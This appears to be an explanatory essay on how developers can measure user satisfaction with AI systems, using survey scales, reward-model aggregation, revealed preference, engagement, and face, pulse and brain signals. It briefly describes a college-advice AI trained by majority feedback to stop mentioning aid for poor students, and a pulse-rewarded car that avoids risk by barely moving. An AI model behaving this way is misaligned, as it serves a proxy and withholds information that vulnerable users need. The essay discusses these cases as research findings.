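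Suppose users can answer "poor", "fair" or "good". Two users of a steady assistant both answer "fair", while two users of an erratic assistant answer "poor" and "good". The table shows each assistant's average score under three ways of numbering the answers.

| Poor, fair, good | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |

All three numberings keep poor, fair and good in the right order. With 1, 2, 3, the assistants tie. With 1, 2, 5, which treats the step from fair to good as three times the step from poor to fair, the erratic assistant leads. With 1, 4, 5, the steady assistant leads. The four answers don't show which numbering is correct.

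Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examine surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of happiness, and we cannot see where in the range a person falls. Ranking two groups by average happiness without assuming how happiness is distributed requires conditions so strict that Bond and Lang doubt any data will ever meet them. Researchers usually assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. But unless both curves have exactly the same spread, stretching the happiness scale can reverse the ranking.

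For example, suppose one group has an average happiness of 0.5 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and another has an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The first group appears happier. Replacing each person's happiness h with exp(h) keeps everyone in the same order and is still compatible with the survey answers, but it stretches the top of the scale. If happiness in each group follows a bell curve, the average of exp(h) is exp(mean + variance/2), where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The averages become 2.7 and 4.2, so the second group now appears happier, because more of its members are in the stretched part of the scale.

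*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* applied the argument to nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children, disability and the dip in happiness in middle age. None of them held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's satisfaction ratings with what they did next. They followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia over four decades. The lower people rated their home, partner, job or health, the more likely they were in the following year to move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital. In nine of 12 cases, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a combined set of economic and social facts, including income and education, though often only slightly. The chance of leaving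 also fell by a similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction, which suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly.

This is a good reply to the claim that the ratings are meaningless, but it does not refute Bond and Lang. Feelings affect both ratings and actions, and we can observe only the ratings and the actions. If people bunched their ratings at the top and their readiness to leave followed the same curve, the graph would still be straight.

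Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, therefore asked people about the spacing directly. British and American participants rated their lives from 0 to 10, then placed the 11 numbers along a line, spacing them to match how they had understood the scale. The average unevenness was 0.17, on a measure where 0 means perfectly even gaps and 1 means that the whole scale is a single jump. The numberings 1, 2, 5 and 1, 4, 5 each score 0.5, so they are much more uneven than the typical person's scale, though even slight unevenness will break a tie.

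They then reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter of the results could change direction under plausible spacings, and about 60 percent could if any spacing was allowed. Results with more precise estimates were much harder to reverse. The relative sizes of effects were far less reliable than their direction. Researchers can be fairly safe in using surveys to find out whether unemployment or low income lowers satisfaction, but their estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job depend heavily on the spacing.

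A developer can therefore put some trust in a large, precise difference between the average ratings of two assistants, but less in a tiny lead or in a claim that one improvement is worth three of another. Kaiser and Lepinteur also note that changing the spacing never changes which group has the higher *median*, the middle rating when all the ratings are put in order. Reporting the median, or the share of users who answered "poor", avoids the spacing problem but ignores some of the differences between users.

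### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Even if everyone spaced their answers evenly, a stricter person who felt the same as Ana might answer 5 where she answers 7. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, we can take ratings at face value only if people's answers are linear, so that each point represents an equal change in feeling, and comparable, so that each point means the same thing to different people and at different times.

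Researchers can check whether different people's ratings are comparable by using *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whose satisfaction everyone rates. If Ana gives an imaginary traveller a higher score than most people do, she is probably a generous rater, and researchers can adjust her other ratings. The method assumes that all raters picture the same traveller, but some may feel more empathy than others or fill in missing details from their own lives.

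Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, combined vignettes with *calibration questions* that are less open to interpretation, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so differences in the answers mostly reflect how people use the scale. They found that two numbers described each person's scale use well: a *shifter*, which moves all of the person's answers up or down, and a *stretcher*, which spreads them out or squeezes them together.

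Suppose the average person rates three circles 40, 60 and 80, while Ana rates them 50, 60 and 70. Her ratings span half as much of the scale, and each one equals half the average rating plus 30. If she rates a trip 75, subtracting 30 and doubling the result gives 90 on the average person's scale. With only a few calibration questions, such corrections are too noisy to rely on for a single person, so Benjamin and colleagues use them to adjust statistics for whole groups.

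In their sample of about 3,350 online workers, the adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several results about anxiety. It mattered most for inequality, because more than half of the apparent variation in well-being between people disappeared after they corrected for scale use and random error. They estimate that general habits account for roughly three fifths of the differences in scale use. However, people may also have habits that apply only when they judge their lives, and a question about circles cannot detect those.

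### Adding people up

Suppose the developer of Ana's assistant must choose one policy for all users. Under policy A, the assistant books the first suitable flight, and under policy B, it shows the alternatives before booking. Sixty percent of users are in a hurry and would rate A at 6 and B at 5 on a ten-point scale. The other 40 percent hate long waits and would rate A at 1 and B at 9.

Suppose 60 percent of people rate A at 6 and B at 5, and the other 40 percent rate A at 1 and B at 9. In a side-by-side comparison, A wins by 60 percent to 40, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry model is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But A's average rating is 4.0, and B's is 6.6. The comparisons favour A because a preference of one point counts as much as a preference of eight.

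Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed the general case of a reward model learning from people who disagree. The training data include which option won but not who was choosing or why, and they call this missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally likely to come up, the standard method ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by its average share of the vote in head-to-head contests with the others.

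With two options, this is majority rule, but with three or more, the ranking of any two can depend on which others are in the dataset. Suppose the dataset also includes policy C, under which the assistant asks 20 questions before it searches. The hurried users rate it 2 and the others rate it 4, so everyone prefers B to C, and 60 percent prefer A to C. A wins 60 percent of the vote against each rival, for an average of 60 percent. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model will therefore score B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either and C is a bad policy that the developer would never adopt.

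The rule also gives people who provide feedback an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the hurried users pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 and A would win again.

The Borda count and the average rating put options in the same order if differences of opinion about each option behave like random noise with the same distribution for every option. They can disagree when one option matters enormously to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poor students. Their feedback would train the AI to stop mentioning it, which would save them a small annoyance but could deprive poorer students of information they need to afford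 college. No analysis of the comparisons can always recover the average rating, because two populations can make the same choices and still differ in how much they care.

A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of likely scores for each response instead of one number. They tested the models on a dataset in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models detected the conflict without being given information about it. Under the standard method, a model preferred a harmful response in 25 percent of cases. Choosing responses by the low end of the range cut this to 13 percent, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

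To prefer B because of its average rating, we have to assume that a point means about as much to a hurried user as to one who hates waiting. A habit of giving high marks doesn't affect the comparison, because each person rates both policies and the habit cancels out, but a habit of spreading ratings further apart can affect it. B's supporters are 40 percent of users and gain eight points each, while A's are 60 percent and gain one. A would provide more satisfaction on average if one point from its supporters represented as much satisfaction as more than 5.3 points from B's. That seems unlikely, so B's lead is fairly robust, but a lead of half a point would not be.

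Some researchers try to give people equal weight by dividing each person's ratings by the spread of that person's ratings. If we do this with only policies A and B, the one-point preference and the eight-point preference become the same size, and A wins by 60 to 40 again. Whitfill and Slocum adjust their labelers' prices in the same way. With many pairs per labeler, we can still see which improvements matter most to each person, but we have to assume that nobody has more at stake overall than anybody else.

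### How people value different levels of satisfaction

Averaging also makes the moral assumption that a point is worth the same whoever receives it. If one assistant leaves all its users at 7 and another leaves half at 10 and half at 4, both average 7. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 300 people in the United Kingdom to find out whether people would regard these outcomes as equally good.

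Participants read about five imaginary people, whose lives ranged from having a job they loved and a close family to being ill and constantly lonely. The typical participant rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a medical decision about themselves, for instance, they could have the life rated 6 for certain or gamble on getting either the 8 or the 4. The chance of getting the worse life started at 1 in 2. If they refused the gamble, it fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in a million. They also chose, as policymakers, whether to give everyone the same life or to give some people a better life and others a worse one, without knowing which group they would be in.

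Let U stand for the value a person places on each life, and p for the chance of the worse life at which the person finds the gamble and the certain outcome equally attractive. Then:

U(6) = p × U(4) + (1 − p) × U(8)

Rearranging gives the weight of the loss relative to the gain:

[U(6) − U(4)] / [U(8) − U(6)] = (1 − p) / p

Someone who values every point equally would be indifferent at p = 1/2, where the ratio is 1. The typical participant refused the personal gamble at 1 in 2 and accepted it at 1 in 5. Cooper and colleagues put the turning point between these, at about 0.32, so falling from 6 to 4 counted about 2.2 times as much as rising from 6 to 8. When choosing for society, the typical participant accepted the gamble only when the chance was down to 1 in 10, which gives a ratio of about 6.

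Excluding gambles that involved death, 79 percent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 percent to inequality between people. Their aversion to inequality had no detectable connection with their politics. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by whether people would choose to live in it without knowing their place in it. On that approach, people should be as averse to social inequality as to personal risk, but 73 percent of participants were more cautious for society than for themselves.

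Cooper and colleagues used these values to reassess life satisfaction in the United Kingdom, where the average is 7.45 out of 10. They calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. It was between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on the method. The lower figure implies that the typical participant would give up nearly 1.8 points of average satisfaction to make everyone equally satisfied.

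This estimate depends on how people understand small risks. If they treat a one-in-a-million chance as much larger, they will look more cautious than they are. After a standard correction for this error, the gap between the average and the equivalent level shrank from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74 points. The choices were also hypothetical, and the calculation divided each participant's values by the spread of those values to give everyone equal influence.

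A disappointing flight matters much less than a lonely life, so a developer should not copy these ratios into a score for bookings. But most participants thought losses at the bottom mattered more than equal gains at the top, and an average rating counts them equally. A developer who agrees with them could publish the percentage of users who gave a 1 or 2 alongside the average, or give low ratings extra weight and state how much.

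## Inferring satisfaction from choices

Ratings depend on how a developer words the question and how people use the scale. A purchase avoids both problems and, unlike a survey answer, costs the buyer money. A person's *revealed preference* is what we infer they want from what they choose.

Suppose Ana's assistant has records of two earlier bookings in which she saw all the flights on offer. In the first, she paid 90 dollars extra to save three hours. In the second, she declined to pay 200 dollars extra to save four. If every hour is worth the same to her, these choices show that an hour is worth at least 30 dollars to her and at most 50. The 780-dollar flight would have cost her an extra 23 dollars for each hour saved, so the assistant could have inferred, without asking, that she would prefer it.

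### What consistent choices show

This kind of inference requires consistent choices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe the standard test. Shoppers who buy one basket of goods when another would have cost no more reveal that they like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they reveal that they strictly prefer the first, because they could have bought the other one and something extra. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out cycles that include a strict preference. If someone's purchases show that they like basket A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they must never buy C when A is cheaper.

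Suppose that in spring an airport lounge pass costs 20 dollars and a taxi ride 10, and Ana buys four passes and one ride for 90 dollars. In autumn the prices are swapped, and she buys one pass and four rides, again for 90 dollars. Each time, she could have bought the other combination for 60 dollars. She has revealed a strict preference for each combination over the other, so either her tastes changed or she wasn't choosing carefully.

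In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of purchases passes this test, some *utility function* explains them all. This function gives every basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets that contain more, and the shopper always buys the highest-scoring basket they can afford. Afriat had to assume that people prefer more to less, because someone indifferent to everything could have bought anything.

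A shopper who passes the test therefore behaves as if maximizing something. The theorem doesn't identify what, and many different functions usually fit the same purchases. Ana's bookings could be perfectly consistent because she is choosing what is comfortable for her, or because she is following her employer's travel policy.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to treating choice as a measure of welfare because people sometimes act from what he called *commitment*, doing what they think they ought to do even when it makes them worse off. People also act from habit, and might book the same airline for years without considering another.

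Choices can also depend on which other options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a polite dinner guest who turns down the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. In another example, a visitor happily stays for tea, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Neither person is confused, but their choices violate a standard condition of consistency because adding an option they don't take changes what they choose.

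An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "taking the last apple" differs from "taking an apple". This is reasonable, but an observer then has to know why the guest refused before deciding which choices to compare. Some economists treat preferences as only patterns of choice and make no claim about anyone's mind. That may be enough to predict sales, but it isn't enough for a developer who wants to know whether Ana was satisfied.

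### Allowing for mistakes

Even someone with stable aims will sometimes misread a departure time. Machine-learning researchers usually allow for this by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option i) = exp(β × U(i)) / [sum of exp(β × U(j)) over every option j]

Here U is the utility of an option to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best one. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular model of random choice for inferring what people want, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard. With two options and β = 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula.

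Suppose an hour is worth 30 dollars to Ana. With the wait included, the 620-dollar flight costs her 890 dollars and the 780-dollar flight costs her 840, so the second is better by 50 dollars. If we treat 50 dollars as one unit of utility, she picks the better flight 50 percent of the time at β = 0, 73 percent at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3.

The model is connected to satisficing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the formula above is the pattern of choice that adds the fewest further assumptions, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

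Researchers often call β the rationality coefficient, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a person is irrational. The formula multiplies β by utility, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a traveller who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β can't be estimated without some known utilities to calibrate it. A developer could, for example, offer people identical seats at prices 50 dollars apart and count how often they pick the cheaper one.

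Guessing β too high is more dangerous than guessing it too low, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found with simulated choices. If Ana clicks on the worse flight by accident, a system that assumes β = 1 puts the chance of such a slip at 27 percent and learns little from the click. A system that assumes β = 10 puts the chance at about 1 in 22,000, so it will infer with near certainty that she doesn't mind waiting.

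As with ratings, errors that lean in one direction don't average out. If people regularly underestimate how unpleasant a long layover will be, more booking data will only make the system more confident in the wrong answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β for comparisons where bias is likely, so that they count for less. This could help if someone knows where the biases are.

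### The flight Ana never saw

Ana may have accepted the 620-dollar flight because she loves to save money, or she may equally have valued her time and not known of a better option.

Suppose the assistant initially thinks Ana's time is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30 dollars an hour. With β = 3, a traveller who saw both flights would take the cheaper one more than 99 percent of the time if an hour was worth 10 dollars to her, and less than 5 percent if it was worth 30. An assistant that assumes Ana saw both will therefore put the odds at 21 to 1 that her time is worth 10 dollars an hour. But she saw only one flight, and travellers of either kind would probably take it rather than stay at home, so her purchase is almost no evidence about the value of her time.

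The assistant created this ambiguity by choosing which options to show her, and it can avoid part of it by recording them. But the record won't show which options she noticed or what she believed about the rest. She might have assumed, for instance, that any flight with a short layover would cost over a thousand dollars.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They model a person as a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce exactly the behaviour we observe.

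Ana might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she chooses. She might want nothing and act from routine, or she might hate everything she chooses because she is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. All three accounts predict the same bookings in every possible situation, so watching her for longer won't show which is true.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation of the facts, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. By this measure, the three odd accounts of Ana are among the simplest. If we had a program for her real goals and real biases, we could also reverse the sign of both and get an explanation of nearly the same length in which she wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof, that the real account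 is probably longer than the odd ones because it has to contain so much detail about human error. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Nobody seriously believes that Ana hates everything she buys. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can dismiss the idea only because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. A developer has to supply such assumptions to a machine. One possible assumption is that people choose better when they have seen the alternatives and have time to think. Ana's two earlier bookings would then count as evidence of what she wants, while her acceptance of the 620-dollar flight would mostly reflect what the assistant told her. Another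 is that people are usually right when they call one of their own choices a mistake. Her remark that she would have taken the other flight would then be enough to conclude that she preferred it.

These assumptions are plausible, but behaviour alone can't confirm them, and people don't all share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A developer should therefore state these assumptions alongside the definition of satisfaction, so that others can dispute them.

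### Choices compared with instructions

Even with these ambiguities, a few of a person's choices can be more useful to an AI than the person's own description of their preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with an extremely long layover. They used gambles, which are easier to control than flights, to test the two ways of conveying preferences.

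Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each person made 13 choices between two lotteries, then wrote a *prompt*, a set of instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. While writing, they could look back at their choices. Later they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang had two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's later choices, one using the person's first 13 choices and the other using their prompt. Participants could win money from the AIs' decisions as well as their own, so they had a reason to write a good prompt.

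| What the AI received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Observed choices had a small but statistically reliable advantage over prompts, on both easy and hard questions. Two observed choices were enough to match the prompt if they were hard or designed to reveal departures from the standard theory of rational gambling. Two easy choices did worse, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

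The AI-written prompts predicted about as well as the choices did, and were more than six times as long as the human-written ones. This suggests that language could express people's preferences, but that people struggled to find the words.

Results varied widely around this average. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants, prompts worked better for 28 percent, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage among people whose behaviour departed most from the standard theory. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The two methods worked about equally well for people who showed no such reversals.

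Participants also chose which kind of information an AI should use on their behalf. Where one method did better, only 56 percent picked it, which is not reliably better than chance. Most chose the method they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. So developers can't rely on users to decide whether to state their preferences or show them. The main results were similar with another model, GPT-5.4. When the AI had both a person's prompt and their choices, and the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent, so the choice of model can affect which evidence the AI follows.

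But predicting choices does not measure satisfaction. Ellis and Huang scored each AI against what people chose later, not by how good those choices were for them. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that copies it gets a perfect score. The reversals involving guaranteed prizes could be mistakes or could express a real liking for certainty, and the score is the same either way. A prompt may even predict badly because it describes how the person would like to choose rather than how they do. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear where stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because people give too much weight to the present. In Ana's case, an AI could predict very accurately that she will accept whatever single flight it shows her, but this wouldn't mean that it was serving her well.

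### Engagement

Online platforms learn about their users mainly from *engagement*, which includes clicks, replies and time spent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that relies on engagement to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have hoped the host would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

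Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two parts. The impulsive part, *system 1*, reacts to each post or video and goes straight to the next if the last one appealed to it. The deliberate part, *system 2*, decides whether to visit the platform, and whether to leave when system 1 has no impulse to continue. They count only system 2's benefit as what the user really wants.

Let q be the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested, and p the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. Each item gives system 2 an average value of v while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. A visit then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and impulse then carries the user through another p/(1 − p) items that are a pure waste of time. This gives:

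Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 stays away and both figures are zero. The table sets v at 2 and W at 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat more compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
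| Much more compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts items can't distinguish the second row from the fifth, although the user gains 10 in one and nothing in the other. As the platform makes its content more compulsive, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits. The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, not to earn advertising money, but it fails because it assumes that what users do shows what they prefer.

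In the model, engagement and benefit rise together when impulse plays no part and the content simply holds people's interest for longer. If content becomes both more compulsive and more valuable, engagement stops being a good guide to benefit beyond some point. System 2 alone decides whether to visit, so a visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. However, a visit shows only that the user expects to gain something.

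The model assumes that a person's considered preferences are the right ones. This seems fair when someone meant to watch one video and watched thirty, but less obviously so when someone thinks they ought to be reading about tax policy and instead enjoys an evening of comedy.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how much what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they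 wanted to see more like it.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a developer who measured only time spent would have overestimated how much users preferred it.

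The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). Readers reported feeling angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the algorithm's selection, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without giving people more content from their own side. Asking people what they want can therefore correct some faults of ranking by engagement while also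 showing them less from the other political side. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer is trying to achieve.

The audit is stronger evidence about those tweets than about social media in general. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and stopping to answer questions about each tweet is unlike scrolling. The third timeline was drawn from only 20 or so tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. The study covered only a single moment, so it can't show whether people would have been more satisfied after a month of either timeline.

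### When behaviour is good evidence

Behavioural data still have the advantage of covering users who never answer surveys, and they accumulate without taking up anyone's time. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom know users' stated preferences, which is one reason engagement remains the main target for ranking. Ellis and Huang's prompts also show that people's choices can reveal something they leave out of a description.

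Choices deserve the most weight as evidence of satisfaction when people could see the alternatives, understood them, had time to think and had something at stake. If Ana books a flight after comparing two, her booking is much better evidence than a click on the only flight on the screen. Both are better evidence than the length of her conversation with the assistant, which may have been long because the assistant kept misunderstanding her.

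A developer can create such choices on purpose. Suppose the assistant shows both flights to 1,000 randomly chosen users, in random order, and 700 pick the one with the short layover. The developer then knows that showing only the cheaper flight would give most of these users a flight they wouldn't choose. Showing both flights removes the hidden alternative that made Ana's purchase hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the 700 will enjoy their trips.

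For weaker signals such as time spent, the developer can ask a sample of users what they wanted and check which behaviours predict their answers. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts people's stated preferences. A long conversation would then raise the assistant's score only if users who had long conversations tended to say they got what they wanted.

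## Reading satisfaction from faces, bodies and brains

Ana rated her mood only now and then during her trip. A camera, a pulse sensor or a cap of electrodes could have recorded something about her every second without asking her anything. Such recordings would also cover users who never give feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that only 1 to 3 percent of users click thumbs up or down, and that asking too often can make people less satisfied.

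Bodily signals can also be harder to fake. Ana might politely give a 5 to a booking that annoyed her, but she has little control over her pulse. Facial expressions are easier to fake, since people who know a machine is learning from them can put on whichever ones suit them. But someone has to work out what caused a racing pulse, whereas a rating is given in answer to a question about the booking.

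### From a frown to a verdict

Suppose Ana's laptop camera records her lowering her brows as the booking confirmation appears. To conclude that she is dissatisfied with the flight, the assistant has to detect the movement, interpret it as annoyance, attribute the annoyance to the booking, and treat it as her judgment of the flight.

Poor light or a cheap camera can make detection fail. Chang and colleagues used webcams to estimate where 83 online workers were looking as they read chatbot answers. The recordings of 39 workers did not meet a quality threshold, and the researchers eventually removed 24 people from the data.

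If the camera does catch the frown, Ana may be annoyed or concentrating on the small print. If she is annoyed, the cause may be the layover, the price or a message from her boss. The frown's timing helps only a little in identifying the cause, because a reaction can start at any point in a window of about six seconds, and a lot can appear on a screen in that time. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching a simulated taxi and found that reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event, when people could see it coming, and 3.6 seconds after it.

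Even annoyance about the flight is evidence only of how Ana feels, and she may still judge the ticket well worth buying.

### How much a face reveals

Inferring feelings from faces has attracted the most criticism. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that we can read people's emotions from their facial movements. It found that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation, and that a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. Companies were already using software to track job applicants' faces. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), the reviewers objected that such software might detect facial movements but not their psychological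 meaning.

Some of the variation might come from untrained people posing emotions badly in a laboratory. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) tested this with photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People also judged the photographs differently once they had read the scenarios.

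The best evidence for a link between facial expressions and feelings comes from spontaneous reactions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This suggests that faces carry some information about feelings, which Barrett and colleagues did not deny. A pattern found across tens of thousands of videos could help a developer compare two versions of an assistant across many users, but it would help much less in explaining a single frown on Ana's face.

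Smiles were a poor signal of satisfaction in the taxi experiment. They were among the most common reactions, but they did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Earlier researchers had trained machines to treat a smile as praise.

### Machines trained on reactions

Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the type of event a person was reacting to directly from movements of the face and head, without naming emotions. Their 17 participants watched a taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 dollars for each passenger and lost 1 dollar for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which events participants ought to welcome. To keep participants from trying to teach the taxi, the researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

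In a later test, ten new people each watched a taxi that adjusted its behaviour to their reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi acting at random. The network was also used to rank the attempts of a robot sorting rubbish. With all the viewers' reactions pooled, it scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the six researchers tried to rank the taxi's events themselves by watching the faces, they averaged 0.21, and only one did clearly better than chance.

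The experiment is good evidence that faces contain usable information when people are paying attention to one thing and want a known result. But Ana's assistant could not label her expressions, because the result she wants would be unknown. She might also be watching television while it searches.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse instead. When people are frightened or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse in a fingertip becomes weaker. Four people with sensors on their fingers each drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes. A neural network learned to predict the strength of their pulse from the view through the windscreen, which made it a kind of reward model for calm. McDuff and Kapoor then trained a simulated car on a mixture of rewards:

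Total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × pulse reward

The car earned the task reward by driving fast, travelling far or reaching a goal. With λ at about 0.25, it learned faster than with the task reward alone, partly because the pulse reward fell before a crash as well as after it. With λ near zero, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Calm is a useful proxy for safety, but an assistant rewarded only for keeping Ana calm might advise her to stay at home.

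### Brain signals

Researchers have also tried to detect disapproval in the brain. *Electroencephalography* (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, including a machine's, the recording often shows a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used this response to teach a simulated robot what human gestures meant. The study detected it in seven people with a balanced accuracy of 91 percent, the average of the success rates for errors and for correct actions.

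That figure is less impressive when mistakes are rare. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 91 percent of mistakes and 91 percent of correct actions, and an assistant makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 actions. The detector will catch about 46 of the mistakes and raise about 86 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its alarms will be wrong. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a short review, found 13 relevant studies, all done in laboratories.

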